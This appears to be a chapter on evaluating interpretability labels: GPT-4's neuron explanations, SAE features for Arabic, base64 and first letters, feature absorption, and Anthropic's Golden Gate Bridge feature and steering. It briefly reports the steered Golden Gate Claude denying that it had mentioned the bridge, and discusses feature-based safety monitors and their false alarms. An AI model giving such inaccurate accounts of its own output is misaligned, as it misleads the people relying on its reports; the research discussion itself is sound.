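This test is demanding because it counts any activation above zero as a firing, so some labels may describe strong firings well and fail only on weak ones. But changing the cutoff would not fix every error. GPT-4 had labelled one neuron "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". When the researchers replaced words like "minor" with opposites like "major", the neuron responded about as strongly, so it apparently responds to the size of a change, whether large or small. Among 100 labels with unexplained firings, at least six left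 out an opposite in this way.

Another neuron was labelled "days of the week", but it also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed the word "on", and it often failed to fire on days that didn't follow "on". A person could have quickly improved this label by trying a few sentences.

How could such labels score at least 0.8? Huang and colleagues explain this with an invented neuron that fires only on "2000" and has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". The label is wrong for half of what it covers. OpenAI's score used ten texts, five with top activations and five random ones. The top texts all contain "2000", so the mistake can show up only if one of the random texts contains "2001". If a fraction $p$ of texts do, the chance of this is

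$$1 - (1-p)^5 \approx 5p$$

If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance is about 0.5%, and the label gets a perfect score the other 99.5% of the time. The score therefore hardly penalises a label for being too broad. Across the 300 neurons, the correlation between OpenAI's score and the results of the new test was −0.1, which shows that a high score isn't enough to trust a label. The score could still be useful, because all 300 labels scored between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation over such a narrow range is often close to zero.

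Vague wording also makes labels harder to test. More than 30% of OpenAI's labels contain the phrase "related to". One label was "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether the neuron should fire on a question mark.

The labels did worse in causal tests. Huang and colleagues chose tasks that GPT-2 XL could do perfectly, such as naming a country's capital or converting miles to kilometres. They replaced some neurons' activations with those from another prompt and counted how often the answer changed to match that prompt. If the labels identify the neurons that carry a concept, replacing the activations of neurons with the best-scoring labels for "locations" should change the capital more often than replacing those of random neurons.

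On most tasks, choosing neurons by GPT-4's labels worked no better than choosing them at random. Only the labels about numbers did better. The researchers also chose neurons without labels, by checking how closely each neuron's activations tracked the concept in the test prompts, and this worked much better on every task. So some neurons do affect the answers, but GPT-4's labels were mostly no help in finding them. Even with the better method, the researchers had to replace hundreds of neurons to change the answers, and they found no task where replacing a single neuron was enough.

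### Bad labels or bad neurons

These results may only show that GPT-4 was a poor explainer, and that a better one would find good labels for the same neurons. OpenAI had some evidence for this. Scores rose with more capable explainers, and also when GPT-4 revised its labels after thinking of possible counterexamples. People still wrote better labels than GPT-4 did. For the "days of the week" neuron, a better label was clearly available.

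There is also evidence that many neurons have no good short label. OpenAI raised the scores by training models with a different activation function (the step that ReLU performs), without changing the explainer. It also searched for directions in layer 10 that were easy to explain. It started from a random direction, had GPT-4 label it, adjusted the direction to match the label better and repeated. Bau Lab reports an average score of 0.718 for these directions, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. This shows that GPT-4 could write high-scoring labels when it had something easier to describe, but not that GPT-2 uses those directions, since the search was designed to raise the score.

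A test with known answers also suggests that language models are fairly good at naming a unit that has one meaning. Bau Lab describes a method called SASC, whose developers built artificial units that each responded to one known concept, then had a language model identify the concept. It succeeded for 88% of the units, and for about 67% when the researchers added a lot of noise or restricted the available texts. The texts came from the same dataset as the concepts, which probably made the task easier.

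Huang and colleagues found that most of the unexplained firings were on inputs that were unrelated to the label but formed a coherent concept of their own. We would expect this from polysemantic neurons, and even if GPT-4 wrote better labels, it could not fit two unrelated concepts into one accurate phrase. Both replies are partly right, but the neurons are probably the larger problem.

### Newer ways of describing neurons

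Researchers have since developed several methods to try to fix these faults. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) surveys the field and describes PRISM, a method that can give a neuron several labels. Other researchers have proposed that a neuron may represent different concepts at different strengths. Some methods also describe a unit's effect on the model's output, then test the description by artificially activating the unit and checking whether the predicted words become more likely.

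Another approach is to let the explainer run experiments. Bau Lab describes MAIA, a system in which a version of GPT-4 studies neurons in image networks. It can generate or edit an image, check how the neuron responds and plan another test. On artificial neurons with known meanings, human judges slightly preferred its labels to human-written ones. A similar system for text might have tested "Wednesday" without "on" before choosing the label "days of the week".

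It is hard to say how much better the newer labels are. The most common test is still OpenAI's correlation score, but Feldhus and Kopf point out that a high score may reflect the simulating model's skill at guessing more than the quality of the label. They recommend more causal tests and a shared benchmark of units with agreed labels, which did not exist when they wrote. Mistakes like those from 2023 still occur, such as the faulty 2026 label "third-person singular verbs" in *SAEExplainer*.

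## Arabic, DNA and base64 features in a one-layer language model

SAE features might be easier to label than GPT-2's neurons, many of which mix unrelated concepts. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic tested this on a very small language model with one layer and 512 neurons. They trained SAEs of several sizes and mostly studied one with 4,096 features. They examined four of its features in detail and labelled them Arabic script, DNA sequences, Hebrew and base64 (a way of writing computer files as text). The labels held up well when the features fired strongly. But the base64 label was too broad, and later research found that features for simple concepts can have gaps that are easy to miss.

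### Testing a label with a set of characters

A program can check whether a text is in Arabic script, while a person has to judge whether it fits a label like "fantasy games". Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, gives Arabic and Hebrew characters their own blocks. DNA sequences use only the letters A, T, C and G, and base64 uses only letters, digits, "+" and "/". Bricken and colleagues could therefore check their labels on about 40 million tokens, most of which they had not selected for activating a feature.

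For each token, they scored how much more likely the text $s$ leading up to it would be in the named context than in the training data as a whole:

$$\text{score}(s) = \log \frac{P(s \mid \text{context})}{P(s)}$$

They estimated $P(s)$ by multiplying the frequencies of the tokens in $s$. For DNA, they gave each letter a probability of 1/4, so the string GATTACA has a probability of $(1/4)^7$, or 1 in 16,384. This is far higher than its probability in ordinary text, so the score is positive.

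For Arabic, Bayes' rule turns the ratio into $P(\text{Arabic} \mid s) / P(\text{Arabic})$. Arabic script makes up about 0.13% of the training tokens, so a string entirely in Arabic characters scores about $\log(1/0.0013)$, or 6.6. A single character from outside the Arabic blocks lowers the score to about −16, so the score is effectively a yes/no test. It makes some mistakes because it counts punctuation that Arabic shares with other scripts as non-Arabic.

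### The Arabic feature

When the Arabic feature fired, the token was in Arabic script 81% of the time. That share rose from 25% for the weakest firings to 98% for activations above 5. Even 25% is nearly 200 times Arabic's share of the training data. Most of the feature's total activation came from Arabic text. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that some of their features might still have other meanings when they fire weakly.

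They measured sensitivity less directly, through the correlation between the feature's activation and the Arabic test, which was 0.74. That correlation depends on both specificity and sensitivity. If the feature were an on/off signal, a correlation of 0.74 and a specificity of 81% would imply a sensitivity of about 68%. The feature's activation varies in strength, so this is only a rough estimate, but the feature clearly misses some Arabic text.

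The researchers could explain some of the misses. In a random selection of texts, the feature failed to fire on five examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", but another Arabic feature fired each time. The model also splits many Arabic characters into two tokens. The main feature usually fires only on the second token, while another feature fires on the first.

To find out whether the model uses the feature, Bricken and colleagues calculated which next tokens the feature makes more likely. The tokens it boosted most formed a separate cluster, mostly of Arabic characters or parts of them. This is good evidence for the label because the SAE was trained only on the model's activations, with no information about their effect on its output. In one text, ablating the feature made the model worse at predicting every token in Arabic script, though better at predicting a full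 stop. The researchers also gave the model the numbers 1 to 10 and fixed the feature at its highest observed value. The model would normally have continued counting, but it wrote Arabic script instead.

The Arabic feature does not seem to be just a single neuron. The researchers searched the top 20 examples of every neuron for Arabic script and found only one, from a neuron whose other examples were almost all in English. The feature's direction also draws on many neurons, 27 of which have a weight of at least 0.1 in magnitude. The neuron that best matched the feature's activations responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is only a small part. Mixing languages in one neuron would be an efficient way to store them in superposition, since a text is rarely in two of them at once. Someone who studied only the neurons would probably have missed that the model represents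 Arabic separately.

Bricken and colleagues also trained a second model on the same data, with different random starting values, and trained an SAE on it. One of the second SAE's features had a correlation of 0.91 with the Arabic feature and was more specific at low activations. The median correlation between the first SAE's features and their best matches in the second model was 0.72, so the Arabic feature is more reproducible than most. However, the two Arabic features' effects on the output had a correlation of only 0.23. Both strongly promoted Arabic tokens, but their small effects on thousands of other tokens looked like unrelated noise, which the researchers attributed to interference. This is a fairly easy test of whether a feature recurs, because the two models had the same design and training data.

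### DNA, Hebrew and base64

The other three features went through similar tests.

| Feature | Correlation with the character test | What the most similar neuron responds to | Correlation with the match in the second model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arabic script | 0.74 | A mixture of non-English languages | 0.91 |
| DNA | 0.80 | Mostly text other than DNA | 0.92 |
| Hebrew | 0.55 | A mixture of non-English languages (the same neuron as for Arabic) | 0.92 |
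| Base64 | 0.38 | Base64, code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses | 0.85 |

A low correlation can come from a flaw in the test rather than in the feature. Bricken and colleagues looked at random examples where the DNA feature and the DNA test disagreed. In all but two, the feature had fired on a DNA sequence that the test missed, for instance because the sequence contained a space. The feature also fired on the punctuation in "5'-TCT", just before the sequence begins. Firing there counts as a mistake if the label is "DNA letters", but it helps the model predict that DNA will follow.

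The base64 test was too broad. It accepted hexadecimal strings, which use only digits and the letters A to F, although the SAE has a separate feature for those. The researchers thought this was the main reason for the correlation of 0.38. That seems plausible, but it also means the correlation is a poor measure of how well the feature detects base64. The activation graphs and random examples are better evidence, and they suggest the feature is quite specific.

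Some of the Hebrew feature's apparent mistakes at high activations were spaces and punctuation. Some of the Hebrew text it misses may be explained by another feature, which fires on the first half of split Hebrew characters. Unlike the DNA feature, the Hebrew feature also fires weakly on other languages with their own scripts.

### One base64 feature becomes three

The base64 feature often didn't fire on single digits in base64 strings. To understand why, Bricken and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes. An SAE with 512 features had one base64 feature, which seemed to fire on every token of a base64 string. The SAE with 4,096 features had three, and one with 16,384 had many more. They called this *feature splitting*.

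Of the three features, the one labelled "base64" fires mainly on letters and the second mainly on digits. Both promote similar next tokens, but the digit feature promotes digits far less. This is because two digits in a row, such as "89", normally become a single token, so a token that is just "8" is unlikely to precede another digit. The model can therefore predict the next token better by distinguishing letters from digits, even in a random base64 string.

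The third feature was harder to understand. It responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", the base64 encoding of six spaces. Its top examples all contained base64 that decodes into readable text, while none of the top examples for the other two features did. The researchers had not thought to look for this distinction and would have missed it if they had stopped at the first label.

The "base64" label was therefore only partly accurate. The feature fires in base64 strings, but "letters in base64" would describe it more accurately. "Base64" is a better label for the single feature in the smallest SAE. A label that is right for one SAE may be too broad for the corresponding feature in a larger one.

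It is unclear which SAE describes the model best. Bricken and colleagues suggested that a model has clusters of very similar features and that a small SAE summarises each cluster. On this view, larger SAEs show more detail and the exact number of features matters less. But they also considered that the SAE's penalty on activity might cause some of the splitting. One of their larger SAEs had over a hundred features that mainly responded to the word "the" in different contexts, such as physics. An SAE can represent "the" in a physics text with one combined feature or with separate features for "the" and "physics". The penalty favours the combined feature because fewer features are active, even if the model represents the two ideas separately. The researchers thought that the model probably does represent some of these combinations directly, since this would let it make sharper predictions.

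### A letter feature that misses "short"

The same penalty can also damage a general feature without replacing it. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied features for the first letter of a word. A program can check the right answer for every token, as it can with Arabic script. They mainly used Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 language models, and prompts that asked the 2-billion-parameter model for a word's first letter.

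In one SAE, feature 6510 looked like a "starts with S" feature. Its F1 score, which is high only if both specificity and sensitivity are high, was 0.81. But the feature did not fire on "short", although the model could spell the word. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fired instead.

Feature 1085 also carries the information about the first letter. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the model's activations to find the direction for "starts with S". Feature 1085 contains about a fifth as much of this direction as the main feature, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount. Ablating feature 1085 lowered the model's preference for the right letter over the others by more than 6 points, while no other feature's effect reached 0.5. When the researchers removed the "starts with S" part from feature 1085 before ablating it, the effect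 disappeared.

Chanin and colleagues call this *feature absorption*. The cause is that "short" always starts with S, so an SAE can save activity by storing both facts in one feature. Let $\mathbf{s}$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $\mathbf{h}$ the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The activations for "short" are then $\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{h}$. Suppose a fraction $\delta$ of $\mathbf{s}$ moves into the "short" feature, and the letter feature fires correspondingly less on that word. The SAE still rebuilds the activations perfectly:

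$$\underbrace{(1-\delta)\,\mathbf{s}}_{\text{letter feature}} + \underbrace{\mathbf{h} + \delta\,\mathbf{s}}_{\text{“short” feature}} = \mathbf{s} + \mathbf{h}$$

The letter feature now has strength $1-\delta$ and the "short" feature has strength 1. Their total falls from 2 without absorption to 1 with full absorption, when the letter feature is inactive. If the penalty also counts the length of each direction, the total falls only to about 1.41. Training similarly favors absorption in an SAE that allows only a fixed number of active features, because absorption frees a place for another feature.

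Chanin and colleagues checked this explanation on artificial data with four known features. When the features occurred independently, an SAE recovered all four. When a specific feature could occur only together with a general one, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one. If the strength of the general feature varied, it sometimes still fired weakly. Absorption also happened, to a lesser degree, when the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time.

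Feature 6510 misses "short", but its top examples would not reveal this, and its specificity could still be perfect. The Arabic feature's failure to fire on "al-" looks similar, since a narrower feature fired instead. But Bricken and colleagues did not test whether the narrower feature had absorbed the general Arabic direction, so this failure may have another cause.

### How common absorption is

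To measure absorption, Chanin and colleagues looked for words that the simple classifier recognised but the letter features missed. They counted a word as absorbed if one other feature contained part of the letter direction and had a much larger effect on the model's answer than any other feature. The rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the classifier got right:

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{absorbed words}}{\text{words the classifier recognised}}$$

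This is probably an underestimate. It leaves out cases where the letter feature fires weakly or where several features absorb the letter together.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones and some they trained on two other language models. It was more common in SAEs with more features or fewer active at once. Allowing more features to be active reduced absorption, but the letter features then tended to fire on more words that started with other letters. No SAE's letter features did as well as the simple classifiers.

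One SAE also showed ordinary feature splitting, with separate features for words starting with a capital "L" and a lowercase "l". Splitting is less of a problem than absorption because a researcher can easily find both features and describe what each does. Absorption leaves exceptions that are hard to guess from a feature's label.

In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) report absorption rates for SAEs with 65,536 features, of which an average of 40 were active per token. BatchTopK, a common design, had an absorption rate of 0.49, so absorption is not limited to a few odd words. BatchTopK also needed about three features to represent each first letter.

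### Designs that reduce absorption

Bussmann and colleagues' Matryoshka SAE lowered the rate from 0.49 to 0.05 and needed only one feature per letter. Named after Russian nesting dolls, it rebuilds the activations several times with increasingly large sets of features. In the Gemma experiment, it used the first 2,048 features, then the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. Suppose the letter feature is in the first set and the "short" feature is in a later one. If the letter feature stopped firing on "short", the first set would rebuild that word's activations less accurately, so training discourages the gap.

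The difference also appeared in a small model trained on children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 features had one that fired on "she", "girl" and female names. In an SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own feature. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features had both a feature for "Lily" and a feature for female names that still fired on "Lily".

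The drawbacks were fairly small. The Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance in Gemma's activations, compared with 72% for BatchTopK, and took about 50% longer to train. In *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), which compared over 200 SAEs across seven designs, Matryoshka SAEs had the best absorption scores. But they still have some absorption, and *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the design does not fully solve the problems of SAEs.

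Some 2026 designs try to avoid the loss of accuracy. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty for pairs of features with similar directions, which favors using one feature to represent a concept consistently across many texts. This reduced absorption compared with BatchTopK without worsening reconstruction. Matryoshka SAEs had even less absorption in the paper's main experiment, but were less accurate. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes another design that does about as well as Matryoshka on absorption, while a third, based on matching pursuit, did worse than an ordinary SAE.

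None of these designs is certain to prevent absorption. Jin and colleagues proved that their penalty discourages it under a certain condition, which held for 88.1% of the 4,555 absorption pairs they checked. *HiPACE* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that Matryoshka training should help, but the argument needs an extra assumption to ensure that the first feature represents the general concept.

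Comparisons between SAE designs also depend on the quality of the tests. Bussmann and colleagues reported that Matryoshka SAEs did much better on two other measures of how well features separate concepts. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found both measures unreliable, partly because an SAE's scores could get worse during training. The paper did not examine the absorption test. Random noise is unlikely to explain the drop in absorption from 0.49 to 0.05, because the drop is large and several teams have found that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption.

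The evidence is narrow for the number of papers, because most of the tests use first letters and many use the same Gemma model. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test to other families of concepts. Checking for gaps is much harder for a concept such as deception, because no program can list all the cases where the feature should fire.

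## The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues reported a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature became the most famous example of what an SAE can find. It fires strongly on texts about the bridge, and when the researchers forced it far above its normal range, the model described itself as the bridge. String matching can't settle whether a text is about the bridge, because a text can discuss the bridge without naming it. The label fits the strongest firings very well, but these are a small minority, and by the paper's own scoring the typical firing is on text unrelated to the bridge.

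### Scoring about 1,000 firings

The feature is labeled 34M/31164353 because it is number 31,164,353 in the SAE with 34 million features. Templeton and colleagues trained this SAE on activations from halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract concepts. About 65% of the SAE's features never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens, which left roughly 12 million in use.

The paper prints several of the bridge feature's top examples, all of which name the bridge. One describes a park next to it, another a trip to see it before sunset, and a third seems to be about a different bridge that people compare with it.

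To measure specificity, the researchers took roughly 1,000 of the feature's firings from the SAE's training data. They asked Claude 3 Opus, a larger model from Anthropic, to score how well the label "Golden Gate Bridge" fitted each one.

| Score | How the label relates to the text |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | Irrelevant to the whole passage |
| 1 | Vaguely related, or related only to a distant part of the passage |
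| 2 | Loosely related to the token that fired, or related to the words around it |
| 3 | Clearly describes the token that fired |

The researchers also checked some of the scores by hand. They plotted the scores against the strength of the firing instead of reporting one overall percentage. The strongest firings all fitted the label well. Some weaker firings were on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments elsewhere.

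The researchers tested three other features in the same way, for brain science, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure. They chose all four for their simple meanings, partly so that Opus could score them reliably. Even these features became less specific as they fired more weakly. The transport feature, for example, fired weakly on mechanical instructions about which holes to use for particular parts.

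Templeton and colleagues suggested several explanations for the weak firings. A feature's strength might represent the model's confidence that a concept is present, or the feature might fire strongly for the bridge and weakly for related things. The label might be slightly wrong, or the SAE might have failed to separate the bridge from other concepts. Features with similar directions could also interfere.

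Interference is plausible because the SAE has features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, a San Francisco park, whose directions are close to the bridge feature's. The SAE could cancel this interference by subtracting a constant from the bridge feature's total before the ReLU step, but the feature would then also miss faint references to the bridge. The researchers did not test which explanation was right, but they were not very worried because they expected weak activations to have little meaning and little effect on the model.

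### Sentences and pictures of the bridge

Templeton and colleagues did not rigorously measure the bridge feature's sensitivity. They mention that sensitivity is hard to measure partly because a feature may represent something narrower than its examples suggest. Tian and colleagues found that some features with automated interpretability scores above 0.9 had a measured sensitivity of zero.

As a basic check, *Scaling Monosemanticity* tested the feature on the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Korean, Russian and Greek, with any English in brackets removed. The bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature on every sentence shown. This is good evidence that the feature does not simply detect an English phrase. But a handful of sentences that define the bridge are about the easiest test possible, so the feature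 could still miss passing mentions of the bridge or descriptions that don't name it.

Robert Aizi, who had worked on SAEs with another team, suggested in *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) that Anthropic search a large body of text for the exact words "Golden Gate Bridge" and plot how strongly the feature fires each time. This test would not cover indirect references, but it would show whether the feature often misses explicit mentions. Outsiders can't run it because Anthropic has not released Sonnet's weights.

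The feature also fires on photographs of the bridge, although the SAE's training data contained only text. This suggests that the model represents the bridge similarly in text and images. However, the researchers picked the example images by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons, so the examples don't show how reliably the feature fires on images of the bridge.

Photographs also activated a group of features that seemed mostly unrelated to their content. The researchers removed these by excluding every feature that fired on a picture of Taylor Swift. Among the remaining features, the bridge feature responded most strongly to a picture of the bridge. The second and third strongest were for places, things and phone numbers in San Francisco, and the fourth was for landmarks and nature trails.

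Other features in the SAE also represent the bridge. The Golden Gate Bridge feature was the most active one on the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge". The next four respond to the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and famous landmarks such as Machu Picchu. Removing the Golden Gate Bridge feature could therefore still leave Sonnet with a lot of information about the bridge.

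### Steering the model

To test whether the feature affects what Sonnet writes, Templeton and colleagues steered it. They replaced its strength $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ with a fixed value $v$ and kept the part of the activations $\mathbf{x}$ that the SAE can't reconstruct, so the later layers received

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \bigl(v - f_i(\mathbf{x})\bigr)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

where $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the feature's direction. They did this at every token. If they had discarded the part that the SAE can't reconstruct, they could not have told whether a change in the output came from the feature or from the missing information.

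For the bridge feature, Anthropic's researchers set $v$ to ten times the feature's highest value on the SAE's training data. Anthropic's announcement, *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model* (2024), gives an example. When a user asks Sonnet about its physical form, it normally answers that it is an AI model and has none. The steered model answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge".

Steering is a real test of the feature's label, because the researchers had based the label only on the inputs that make the feature fire. The feature could have had no effect on the output, or an unrelated one. But steering does not always distinguish between similar labels. When the researchers raised the transport feature to five times its maximum, the model also mentioned a bridge where it otherwise would not have. The result for the bridge feature is more convincing because the model specifically named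 the Golden Gate Bridge.

### Golden Gate Claude

Later that week, Anthropic made Golden Gate Claude, a version of Sonnet with the feature turned up, available on its website for 24 hours. When people asked how to spend $10, it suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When they asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Willison (2024) posted a recipe it wrote in which the cook wipes away any fog and pours warm chocolate over the bridge.

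In its post about the demonstration, Anthropic called the intervention "a precise, surgical change" to the model's internal activations. It said it had not told the model to play a role, added hidden instructions or trained it on new data. The change was precise in that it involved only one feature, but its effects were less so, and Anthropic warned users that the model might behave in unexpected and even jarring ways.

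In *golden gate claude, round 1*, one user's transcript published by riceissa (2024), the model's first message welcomed the user to the Golden Gate Bridge. When the user asked why it kept mentioning the bridge, it denied having done so. The user then challenged it to go ten messages without mentioning the bridge or San Francisco. It accepted but soon mentioned San Francisco, and it failed again each time they restarted. On the last attempt, it described the bridge rising to the west, then said it couldn't resist.

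Transformer's *Claude can identify its 'intrusive thoughts'* describes a similar exchange about apple pie. The model interrupted itself with "Whoops, let me start over", then wrote that it could not picture making a pie without the bridge. The exchange made Jack Lindsey, an Anthropic researcher, wonder whether a model that notices its own strange output could also detect the internal activity that caused it.

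These conversations suggest that the model could still understand an instruction to avoid the bridge but often couldn't follow it. They also suggest that steering can make a model less accurate about what it has already written. But people shared these individual conversations because they were funny or strange, so we can't use them to estimate how often the steered model mentioned the bridge or how much worse it became at other tasks.

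### The typical firing is irrelevant

Aizi agreed that the feature represents the bridge when it is very active, but he objected to naming it after its strongest firings. He pointed out that the median firing in the paper's graph gets a score of 0, "irrelevant". He estimated by eye that fewer than 10% of the firings are strong enough for the label to fit. He compared the name to calling water "the drowning liquid", since water is associated with drowning only in extreme cases.

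If the median score is 0, at least half of the firings score 0, so the feature's specificity is at most 50%, even if we count every vague connection as a success. If Aizi's stricter estimate is right, it is under 10%. The zeros also make it harder to explain the weak firings as responses to related landmarks, because a firing on Alcatraz should score at least 1 for a vague connection, unless Opus scored it too harshly.

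The feature's firings can be informative even if most of them are unrelated to the bridge. Suppose one token in 100,000 is about the bridge, and 8% of the feature's firings are on those tokens. A firing then makes it 8,000 times as likely that the token is about the bridge. The feature would still be a poor trigger for automatic action, because 92% of its firings would be on unrelated tokens.

Aizi thought the problem mattered for safety systems. A system that shut down a model whenever a feature labeled as detecting code errors fired, for example, would be set off by many things that were not errors. The label may still be good enough for someone who wants to force the feature to a high value.

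Aizi also argued that the paper's presentation hides the problem. "Scaling Monosemanticity" names the feature after its top examples and steers it at ten times its maximum activation. It also samples examples from evenly spaced ranges of activation, which gives the rare strong firings as much space as the common weak ones. An easy improvement, which Aizi suggested, would be to state what share of all firings each range contains.

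### Whether weak firings matter

A commenter who had worked with Aizi on earlier research replied to his post. The commenter agreed that people shouldn't define features by their top examples, but thought that counting all activations equally was also unfair, because removing weak activations harms a model's predictions less than removing strong ones. The commenter therefore recommended activation-weighted specificity.

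The result depends on how much stronger the relevant firings are. If a share $s$ of the firings fit the label, and these are on average $r$ times as strong as the rest, then

$$\text{activation-weighted specificity} = \frac{s\,r}{s\,r + (1 - s)}$$

When $s$ is 8%, the result is 47% if the relevant firings are 10 times as strong as the others, and 72% if they are 30 times as strong. Templeton and colleagues did not report this ratio for the bridge feature, so we don't know how much the weighting would help.

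Templeton and colleagues argue that a feature's largest activations have the most influence on what the model does. Later layers may not respond in proportion to a feature's strength, but it would be odd if strong activations usually had less effect than weak ones. They also report that rounding weak feature activations down to zero doesn't make an SAE's reconstruction of the model's activations much less accurate.

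This applies only to different firings of the same feature. Across different features, how strongly a feature fires is a poor guide to how much it affects the model's output. Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and ablated features one at a time to see which ones affected the answer. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effects. A feature for Bryant's team, the Los Angeles Lakers, helped to show how the model reached its answer, although it was only the 70th most active. Over two such prompts, the correlation between a feature's activation and the effect of ablating it was 0.12.

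The same commenter raised a problem with ignoring weak firings. Suppose a later part of the model combines the bridge feature with one for positive sentiment. Someone who understands only the bridge feature's strong firings could explain the result for an enthusiastic text about the bridge, but not for other text on which the feature fires weakly. Several weakly active features might also combine to represent deception, even though none of their labels mention it, and researchers who looked only at strong firings would miss this.

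Aizi accepted that hiding every activation below about half of a feature's maximum might be useful, because a researcher would then see only the concepts that the model was strongly representing. But he asked how many tokens would have any features left. If most had none, the labels would explain a few striking cases and leave out most of the model's computation. This is probably the strongest version of his objection, and anyone with access to the SAE could easily test it.

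Both sides seem right about different uses of the label. The strong activations matter for finding a direction that makes the model talk about the bridge. But researchers explaining how Sonnet processes ordinary text can't dismiss the weak activations just because each has a small effect, since a token can have hundreds of active features.

### What steering at ten times the maximum can show

Anthropic concluded from steering that its features are "likely to be a faithful part" of how the model represents the world. Steering does show that the later layers can turn this direction into sensible text about the bridge. That would be unlikely if the direction were unrelated to the bridge, since almost all directions would produce something else or nonsense.

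Templeton and colleagues also compared steering with features to a simpler method. They took seven features that had steered the model successfully and that they could find from one or two examples. From similar examples, they calculated the average difference in activations between texts with and without each concept, and added that difference to the model's activations instead. This worked about as well for two of the concepts and failed for the other five, even after the researchers tried many strengths. The features therefore seem to be better directions than a researcher would get from a couple of examples. The researchers acknowledged that the comparison is less informative about how features compare with directions calculated from a large dataset.

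Steering set the feature to ten times its maximum, a value that never occurs naturally. The researchers usually had to go beyond the normal range to get interesting results. They suspected this was because a concept normally activates several related features together, while they were changing only one. That would fit with five features being active on the word "Bridge". Values around 100 times the maximum usually made the model produce nonsense, such as the same token repeated endlessly.

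Steering at ten times the feature's maximum doesn't show what its weak activations mean. An activation at a tenth of the maximum is 100 times weaker than the steered value, and the model might use it for something else. The result also doesn't show that Sonnet needs the feature to discuss the bridge. Ablating the feature during normal conversations about the bridge would test that more directly, although related features might compensate for the loss. Another test would be to swap the feature's value between two ordinary texts, one about the bridge and one about another landmark, which would keep it within its natural range.

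### Repeating the tests with a coffee feature

Outsiders can't test the bridge feature directly, so Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, repeated the tests on an open model, Llama 3.1 8B. They wanted to know whether Templeton and colleagues' methods would work elsewhere, and whether the successful examples were typical. They used existing SAEs for each of the model's 32 layers, with 32,768 features per layer. Another language model, o4-mini, had written the feature labels.

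They chose feature 9463 in layer 18, written 18/9463, for its clear meaning. Its label is "mentions of coffee and related terms". In an English passage about a café, it fired on words like "coffee" and "espresso" but missed some specialised terms, such as "ristretto" and "crema". It also fired on coffee terms in German and Japanese translations of the passage, which native speakers had checked.

Ronge and colleagues adapted the four-level rubric by writing several sentences for each level, from quantum physics at level 0 to a cappuccino in a busy coffeehouse at level 3. The feature's average and maximum activations both rose with each level. Templeton and colleagues had started with the feature's firings and checked whether each one fitted the label, whereas Ronge and colleagues started with sentences and measured how strongly the feature fired, so their test partly measures sensitivity.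 They used too few sentences to show how the feature typically fires in ordinary text, and Aizi's objection might apply to their test too.

Steering also worked. The model completed "My favorite drink is" with a margarita when unsteered and with coffee when steered. When the researchers pushed the feature in the negative direction, the model no longer produced "coffee" after a sentence about a Brazilian crop that Swedes have at breakfast. Steering with features for sadness, lists and phrases like "would have" also had the expected effects. Steering worked best in the middle layers. In early layers it tended to make the output chaotic, and in late layers it had little effect.

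The paper gives its steering strengths as coefficients, not as multiples of a feature's maximum activation, so its coefficient of 10 is not comparable with the value of ten times the maximum that Templeton and colleagues used.

### Labels that mistake a word for a concept

Other features did not match their labels. Feature 29/30028 has the label "references to coffee", but it responds to the token "coff" and so also fires on "coffin". The researchers gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The model normally continued with "coffin", but when they suppressed the feature, it used words such as "casket".

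A feature labelled for Morocco had the same problem. It responded to "mor" in words like "morsel" and "morals", and steering it affected those words too. Another feature, labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences", also fired on "exposure" in a text about photography. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model stopped using the word in a sentence about camera settings.

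In all three cases, the effects of steering matched the inputs that made the feature fire, but the label was wrong. The coffin feature seems to consistently represent a word fragment rather than a drink, so a better label could describe it accurately. Ronge and colleagues see a deeper problem, because SAEs were meant to find concepts like those people use, and a sequence of letters is not one.

That objection is fair against the claim that every feature represents a human concept. But a language model also needs information about spelling and word fragments to write text, so it is not surprising that some features represent it, particularly in layer 29 of 32, close to where the model predicts its next token. This explanation fits the Morocco and "exposure" features less well, since they come from the same middle layer as the successful coffee feature.

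The bridge feature seems free of the kind of error that caused the coffin label, because a detector of English word fragments would not fire on Chinese or Greek text, or on a photograph. The check on Wikipedia's sentences was small, but it rules out this kind of error.

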